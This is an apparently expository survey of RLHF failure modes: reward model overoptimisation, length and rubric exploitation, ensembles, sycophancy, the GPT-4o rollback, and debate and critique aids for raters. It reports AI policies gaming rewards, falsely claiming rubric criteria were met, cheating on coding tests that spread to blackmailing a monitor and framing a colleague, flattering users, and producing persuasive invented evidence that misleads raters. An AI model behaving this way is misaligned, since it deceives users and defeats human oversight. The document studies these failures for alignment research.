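Tracking response quality throughout training with human raters would take an enormous number of judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which it called the "gold" model. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each proxy. The gold model then scored the policies' responses. The experiment treated this score as true quality, so the researchers could measure quality as often as they liked.

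The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy's score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Quality starts at zero, $\alpha$ determines the early gain, and $\beta$ determines how fast it erodes. This $\beta$ is a constant fitted to the results and is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.

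Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ as illustrative values for best-of-n. The slope of the curve is $1 - 0.4d$, so quality peaks at $d = 2.5$ and is back at its starting level at $d = 5$:

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.36 | 0.99 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

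With these values, 16 samples capture about four fifths of the possible gain, and losing all of the gain would take more samples than anyone could practically generate. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning can easily go too far, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Its gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20 nats and the return to zero at about 148. The formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. The two methods' curves shouldn't be compared at the same KL divergence, since reinforcement learning also changes the policy in ways that don't affect the reward. When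 Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

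### From the gold model to real raters

The experiment measures the damage done when the proxy copies the gold model imperfectly. It can't measure the gold model's own mistakes, such as a high score for an answer that only looks right, and Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike those of human raters. Both models were GPT-3 models, so they probably shared some errors that the gold score couldn't reveal. Developers therefore can't learn much from the fitted constants about when to stop a real training run.

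The general pattern has better support, because it also appears with human comparisons and different judges. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on the Anthropic and Reddit comparisons and scored the resulting policies with a larger reward model. In several runs, that score fell while the training objective kept improving. Using PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on the comparisons, as the judge revealed more of these declines than the larger reward model did. Anthropic's check with two halves of its data probably understated the problem for a similar reason, since both of its reward models came from the same pretraining.

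DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. With loose constraints, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The largest model and IPO were less prone to the decline. The likely cause is the flaw in DPO's loss that lets probability move to responses no rater has seen.

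### How much of the improvement is length

Length is the best-studied exploit because it is easy to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. To separate the effect of length from other changes, they sorted the responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after training within each band. The reward within a band would rise if the policy had learned to write better answers of the same length, but not if it had only learned to write longer ones.

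They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. As a further control, they sampled eight responses from the SFT model and kept the longest.

| | WebGPT (questions, human judgements) | Stack (technical questions, upvotes) | RLCD (conversation, synthetic preferences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
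| Share of reward gain left within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT: reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT: length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate against SFT: longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A learned reward model was therefore hardly more useful than a word count. The 2% figure is unreliable because the answers before and after PPO barely overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which left more overlap, the figure was 15%. The win rates come from language models simulating human annotators, and these models can also be biased towards longer answers.

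Even so, length alone didn't determine which answers the judges preferred. On WebGPT, the length formula produced answers that averaged 118 tokens and had a higher win rate than the longest-of-eight answers, which averaged 141. Without the KL penalty, the formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, although the answers got longer. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

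The share due to length depends on the task and the raters, since it was only about a third for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries.

The effect of length on reward is harder to remove than to measure. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward, training made no progress on two of the three datasets. They also balanced the comparisons so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. On WebGPT, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Adding artificial comparisons to the data worked better, cutting the correlation to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy. No single change worked everywhere, and answers were still longer than the SFT model's.

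Length is only one of many exploits. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, the win rate still peaked and then fell.

### Stronger penalties and earlier stopping

In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model, protected the gold score no better than stopping training earlier would have. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with and without the penalty, while the proxy's score was higher with it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment with the length formula, though, the penalty also changed what kind of long answer the policy learned to write.

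A strong penalty also limits real improvement. Tripling the penalty on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the resulting policy won only 45% of comparisons with the one trained normally.

The training reward doesn't show when to stop training. In four runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026), it was highest at or just before the final checkpoint, even when quality had peaked much earlier. The paper proposes a check that needs no outside judge during training. The policy writes ten responses with the grading criteria in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the criteria. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the criteria. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where a panel of three stronger models rated the policy highest. The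 check can show when training has stopped helping, but it would not detect a fault in the criteria themselves.

### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* scores every response with several reward models and combines the results by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If the models make different mistakes, then when one scores a response too highly, the others probably won't all make the same error.

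*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ways to combine scores from several reward models, using artificial gold labels. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement between the models eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. With PPO, both methods reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty removed the rest. Averaging the scores still led to overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

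The results with human comparisons were less complete. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models, identical except for the random seed, and made five reward models from each. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two reward models with different pretraining picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. On Reddit summaries with the biggest models, best-of-n beat the SFT model in 85.3% of comparisons when it used a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of five separately pretrained members.

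Few developers can afford to pretrain a model five times. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a cheaper design with one network and three output layers, which performed about as well as three separate reward models. But those outputs share even more than the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' weaker ensemble did, and an ensemble can't correct mistakes that all its members share. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, every member of the ensemble rewarded the same changes in the model's output. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

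*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the mathematical reason. As an ensemble of reward models grows, its members' independent errors cancel and the policy approaches the best one for their average reward, even if that average is biased.

*HARVE* (2026) targets the shared mistake directly by finding directions in a reward model's internal state that correspond to known exploits and removing them from the layer that produces the score. Across eight open reward models, this raised the rate of correct preferences on the targeted exploits by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for fine-tuning. The method only works on exploits already identified, and these results come from benchmarks rather than from training a policy.

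### Fresh comparisons

Gao and colleagues' curve gives a rough idea of how much it could help to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. Split a run of length $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model and each covering a distance $d/k$. The gains add up to

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\left(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k\right)$$

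so the extra gain is $\beta d \log k$. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 4.5$, a second round would raise true quality from about 1.8 to 3.0.

That is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, although Anthropic's became less accurate as the responses improved. It also assumes that the distances simply add. Gao and colleagues didn't test the calculation, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short. The best practical evidence is still Anthropic's test, in which the policy trained partly on newer data did better.

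### Checklists and rubrics

Developers can also replace the single score with explicit criteria. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) has a language model write a list of requirements for each prompt. Each requirement is objective and covers one point, so a judge can check it separately. Longer lists with weights are usually called *rubrics*. A response to the moon-landing prompt might earn points for naming the Moon, using short words and keeping to a few sentences.

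These criteria are readable, but a policy can exploit them too. In early experiments for the checklist paper, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways this goes wrong. The first is that the judge misapplies the criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured what share the panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or giving credit for a point that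 the response only implied.

The second problem is the rubric, and a better judge doesn't fix it. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the model from before training on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the model from before training on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and listing everything an answer should leave out is much harder.

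The panel also consists of language models, and its instructions included conciseness as a criterion, which may have counted against long answers. But its members agreed on the direction of every change, and the loss of accuracy is a problem regardless of how long the answers are.

Policies can also learn to praise their own responses. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a policy trained on rubrics increasingly claimed to have met the criteria when the derivation or explanation was missing, and that the judge could reward this. By step 600, all eight responses got full marks on 41% of prompts, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished between them. As a remedy for grading, the paper tests requiring the judge to quote the text that satisfies each criterion.

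*Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that the policy never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Neither method can easily add a criterion that nobody has thought of.

### Which flaws a policy finds

A judge can have a glaring flaw that no policy ever exploits. Some language models that check mathematical answers will accept a lone opening bracket as correct. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows that whether a policy learns to exploit a flaw depends on how often it produces such a response multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose training uses 256 responses per step. A trick that makes up 2% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that makes up 0.5% and is accepted 90% of the time earns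 about one, so the policy will probably learn the first trick sooner, although the second is the worse flaw.

In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, this product correctly identified the first trick every time, while the judge's error rate alone identified it in six. All 12 runs used hard problems. GRPO gives a trick an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only accepted response in a group of eight, but about 0.5 if six of the eight are accepted.

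Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune their small policy on the tricks first. Without this, the policy almost never produced one, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. That is only mildly reassuring, because longer runs generate far more responses and a stronger policy may try different tricks. Their advice to sample the starting policy as well as test the judge is still practical.

### Whether exploitation spreads

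Exploiting a reward can lead to longer answers and false claims of success, and it might also change how a model behaves in other situations. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy can learn a general strategy of influencing the evaluator instead of doing the task.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that a model that learns to cheat on one task can also behave worse on unrelated ones. They gave Llama 3.3 70B programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, rewarded it for passing them, and included some ways to cheat in the prompt. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end. These models also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one where an AI could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for a trading violation.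 Models that never learned to cheat showed no increase in bad behavior.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the spread, although Jose and Stastny cite another team's replication, which found no measurable benefit. Teaching the model the same idea beforehand, through about 56,000 synthetic documents, made it speak more favourably of cheating. After learning to cheat, it also became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

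The reward in these experiments came from coding tests, and the exploits, such as ending the program before the tests could run, were plainly cheating. A policy that learns to add bullet points because a reward model scores them highly breaks no obvious rule, so the same training effect may be much weaker or absent for rewards learned from human preferences.

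## When the people judging are wrong

A reward model can predict people's approval perfectly and still make a policy worse if people approve of the wrong things. Suppose a user writes that the moon landing was faked, and most raters prefer a friendly reply that treats the question as open over one that corrects the user. A reward model that scores the friendly reply higher predicts the raters' preference correctly, so more comparisons or an ensemble of reward models would only make the scores reflect the same bad preference more reliably. Those methods can help with overoptimisation, where the policy finds responses that score well but that people wouldn't choose.

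Wang and colleagues count sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, because in both cases training optimizes for something other than what developers want. But reward model errors and rater errors need different remedies, so it is worth finding out which problem a policy has. The reward model is at fault if raters dislike the policy's high-scoring responses, and the raters are at fault if they like those responses but a slower, better-informed check finds them wrong.

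### What raters and reward models prefer

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants judged a poem or an argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it. When the researchers responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

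All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of those choices, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

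A second experiment gave raters a harder task. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write replies that agreed with them, keeping the best of 4,096 attempts according to a reward model. Claude 2's reward model preferred these replies to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that also explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their choices. Some of them probably couldn't tell which reply was right.

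Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 responses made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 began to repeat mistakes about poets and give biased feedback more often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

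The same reward model selected less sycophantic responses when the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers, so it could apparently detect more of the errors than its ordinary scores reflected.

### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes the problem worse. Because the best policy under a KL penalty weights responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, agreement with a false claim becomes more common exactly when

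$$\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over agreeing responses} \;>\; \text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over correcting responses}$$

where both averages are over the reference model's responses. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing response 1 and every correction 0.5. The optimal policy agrees 29% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 0.25.

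Giving corrections a higher average score doesn't always prevent this. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 3. Agreeing responses then average only 0.3. With a very strong penalty (β = 10), agreement becomes slightly less common, but at β = 1 it rises from 20% to 31% because the policy learns to write the charming responses.

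To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or objection. For each, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, so its overall effect depends on the mix of prompts. That may be why Sharma and colleagues saw sycophancy both increase and decrease.

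The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common than it was in the reference model. In the first example it would be 0.5, the whole gap between the two scores. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The method also needs a detector for such agreement, which a policy might learn to fool.

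Raters' preference for agreement is weaker and patchier than this account might suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. At Meta, they used a language model to grade how far responses in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was sound. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

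| User's claim | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with bad moral claims, while Community Alignment raters slightly penalised it. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and instructions as well as in their judges, so the cause isn't clear. But the difference suggests that developers can reduce the problem by changing how they collect comparisons. A policy could still learn a general habit of agreeing from the cases where agreement was right.

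### Flattery's effect on the person flattered

People asking for advice about their own lives have more at stake than hired raters. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged that all these posters were in the wrong. Eleven language models, on average, responded to 51% of the posts by saying the poster was not at fault.

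The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic version that affirmed their actions, and half got one that didn't. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about a point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

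A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the version that left people less willing to reconcile. The study measured people's intentions right after a chat but not their later behavior, and nobody independently judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. The version that *Science* published in 2026 reports the same general result from three experiments with 2,405 participants.

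### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

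The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

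The checks before release failed in a similar way. The update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good.

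This is good evidence that optimising for users' approval can go wrong in practice, but weaker evidence against using hired raters. OpenAI doesn't say exactly what its main reward consisted of, though that reward had limited sycophancy until the new signal weakened its influence.

### Errors that persuade

Raters can also approve of a wrong answer because they don't notice the error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to notice, using two tasks with known answers. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and a coding model of the same size wrote programs.

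The researchers trained both models with PPO. For the questions, they used a reward model trained either on Arena votes or on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they watched how people checked code and saw them write two or three simple tests, so they based the reward on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person and another.

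Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests of their own. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the raters' verdicts a great deal:

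| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Raters' comments and the outputs show some of what changed. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes started out arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained coding model wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the raters' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8%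 of the full test set and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet the rater judged only the trained model's program correct. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the question-answering experiment. The code cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. It also never gave the reward model the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only score arguments on whether they sounded good.

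They repeated the Arena version with a newer Llama model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passage for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that the missing text was a large part of the problem. They didn't repeat the human study or test the other reward model.

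Wen and colleagues reply in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that cutting long texts is common when computing power is limited. They also say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read it. Their critics answer that Wen and colleagues' paper mentions neither choice.

The critics are right that the question-answering result is weak evidence about a competently run pipeline. It also mixes two failures, because the raters could consult the passage and the reward model couldn't. The programming result is stronger because the reward closely matched what people approved of, which is the failure at issue here. The experiment's code cut about a third of the programming problems short and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and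 colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. The results suggest that training on hurried approval can make errors more persuasive, but nobody knows how large the effect is in ordinary use.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, place errors like these in a wider survey. They call a problem tractable if better practice could deal with it inside RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF:

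| Step | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Finding representative raters; raters' harmful biases; deliberate poisoning of the data; careless mistakes; raters who see only part of what happened; biased choice of examples | Tasks too hard for people to judge; raters who can be misled; the trade-off between cost and quality; the trade-off between rich and efficient feedback |
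| Reward model | The cost and difficulty of evaluating it | Representing one person's values; representing a diverse society with one reward; wrong generalisation from correct labels; reward hacking |
| Policy | Unstable optimisation; vulnerability to attacks; biases from pretraining; loss of variety | Failure in new situations despite correct rewards; a tendency to seek power |

Training the reward model and the policy together creates two more problems, both tractable. According to the survey, the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is soft. It discusses sycophancy under both raters' biases, which it classes as tractable, and policies misleading raters, which it classes as fundamental.

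Later work supports the claim that policies can exploit misled raters, but not that they always do. Best-of-n sampling reduced some kinds of sycophancy in Sharma and colleagues' tests, and one of Meta's three datasets hardly rewarded agreement. Developers can evidently reduce flattery somewhat by choosing their data well, but no choice among raters' judgements would reveal an error that none of those raters can detect.

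People can't judge hard tasks well without help. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries. Wen and colleagues' raters were wrong about 31% of programs even before the model was trained with RLHF. It is more useful to ask how much better people judge with help. If assisted raters supply the comparisons for a reward model, the method is still RLHF by the survey's definition, so the problem would be fundamental only where help stops working.

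### Help for the raters

Language models can help human judges by writing critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that such critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these imaginary bugs than the model did alone, and caught about as many real ones.

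In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) took reading questions from the same source as Wen and colleagues, but used judges who couldn't read the passage. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate between language models, compared with 60% without one. An earlier study with human debaters, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), also tested whether having an opponent matters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single advocate, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

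People's judgements did improve, but none of the four studies trained an assistant on the improved judgements and checked whether it became more truthful. Wen and colleagues note that most research on assistance hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, naming Saunders and colleagues as an exception. Reading comprehension also suits debate because a debater can settle a point by quoting the passage, but a dispute about whether someone should apologise to a friend has no passage to quote.

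In the Constitutional AI work, raters preferred the assistant trained on written principles, but that comparison was about harmlessness and doesn't show that principles prevent sycophancy. Principles can even encourage it, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they trained a small Llama model with grading criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than that of models trained with those values played down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. When they picked values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

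Verifiable rewards take the rater out of training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actual correctness, accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled human raters far less often. This is the most direct evidence that the raters' weaknesses, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors persuasive. But Wang and colleagues point out that a lucky guess with an invented derivation gets the same reward as a sound solution, and most advice and writing can't be checked this way.

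### A first layer or a false assurance

Casper and colleagues consider RLHF useful but incomplete, and recommend combining it with other safety measures that fail in different ways. On this view, a method that makes a model more helpful and removes most of its obvious faults is worth having even if some faults remain.

Wen and colleagues worry more that RLHF hides the faults that remain. Developers usually find a bad policy by reading some of its responses, but a policy that has learned to persuade raters may also persuade developers. Human evaluations would then show progress that isn't real. Shapira and colleagues treat sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a fault in the reward model, and see this as a reason to use feedback that doesn't come from people.

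Much of the disagreement is about whether the other safety measures miss the same errors as the raters. If training lets through 10% of some kind of error and an independent check misses 10% of those, only 1% reach users. A check by another group of people with the same beliefs and the same three minutes to judge may miss nearly all the errors that training let through. OpenAI had several checks in place in April 2025, but its user tests measured the same kind of approval as the new reward, and the only useful warning came from testers who weren't being asked whether they liked the answers.

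## Why writing and interactive tools are called underexplored

Most people who judge responses for RLHF will never use them, whereas someone who writes an essay with an assistant asks for the text, edits it and puts their name on the result. Since 2022, researchers who study writing assistants have complained that language model developers neglect this kind of use. Most criticized how developers test models, and only some criticized how developers train them.

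### Who makes the claim

Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) come closest to saying that training for writing tools is underexplored. In *CoAuthor*, they wrote that most language models were "trained and evaluated on datasets that do not consider interactive settings", and proposed training models on the suggestions that writers accepted, dismissed or changed.

Others make the point only about testing. Later in 2022, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues) observed that almost all benchmarks score a model's output without involving a user. *Parachute* (Shen and Wu, 2023) reports few known studies of how collaboration between writer and model changes during writing. *COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) does use the word "under-explored", but for agents that involve the writer at every stage from brainstorming to review. None of these papers says that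 preference training for writing tools is underexplored. The 2022 paper even notes that many earlier studies had treated interaction as a signal for improving models.

*A Design Space for Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants* (Lee, Gero and colleagues, 2024) reviews 115 papers, selected from 419 candidates collected in August 2023, but it can't show how rare preference training is. It excluded papers that studied a model without a user and an interface, which would rule out a lot of work on training. It lists reinforcement learning as one of four ways to train a model, alongside supervised, unsupervised and self-supervised learning. It cites one example of reinforcement learning and six of supervised learning, but these are illustrations, not counts. The review does identify other gaps: it found no study that followed writers beyond a single session, and none of the 115 papers dealt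 with legal issues or described an assistant becoming part of established working practice.

### Judging a response and judging an interaction

Suppose a parent is writing an explanation of the moon landing to read to their six-year-old. A tool could suggest a polished paragraph or a good opening sentence. A rater who sees both as finished responses will probably choose the paragraph. The parent may prefer the sentence because they can continue it in their own words, and may delete most of a paragraph that doesn't sound like them.

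Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MindCopilot*, describe this process formally. At step $t$ the document is in state $s_t$ and the assistant offers a suggestion $a_t$. The writer reacts with $u_t$, by accepting, editing or rejecting it, and the document becomes

$$s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

Standard RLHF rewards the policy only for its current output, $a_t$. When someone writes with an assistant, their reaction to each suggestion determines what the assistant sees next, so a suggestion that looks weaker by itself can lead to a better document.

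Users also adapt to the model. In the 2022 evaluation study, people using the original GPT-3 learned to type the start of a statement, such as "cancer is caused by", instead of a question. Training data from these people would partly reflect that model's weaknesses rather than what they wanted from an assistant.

Writers may also want things a reader can't see in the text, such as control over it, a sense of ownership, or practice at writing. Shen and Wu imagine a first-year student and a professor who each write a scientific paper with a model. The professor's paper will probably be better, but the student may have gained far more from the help, and scores for the finished papers wouldn't measure that gain.

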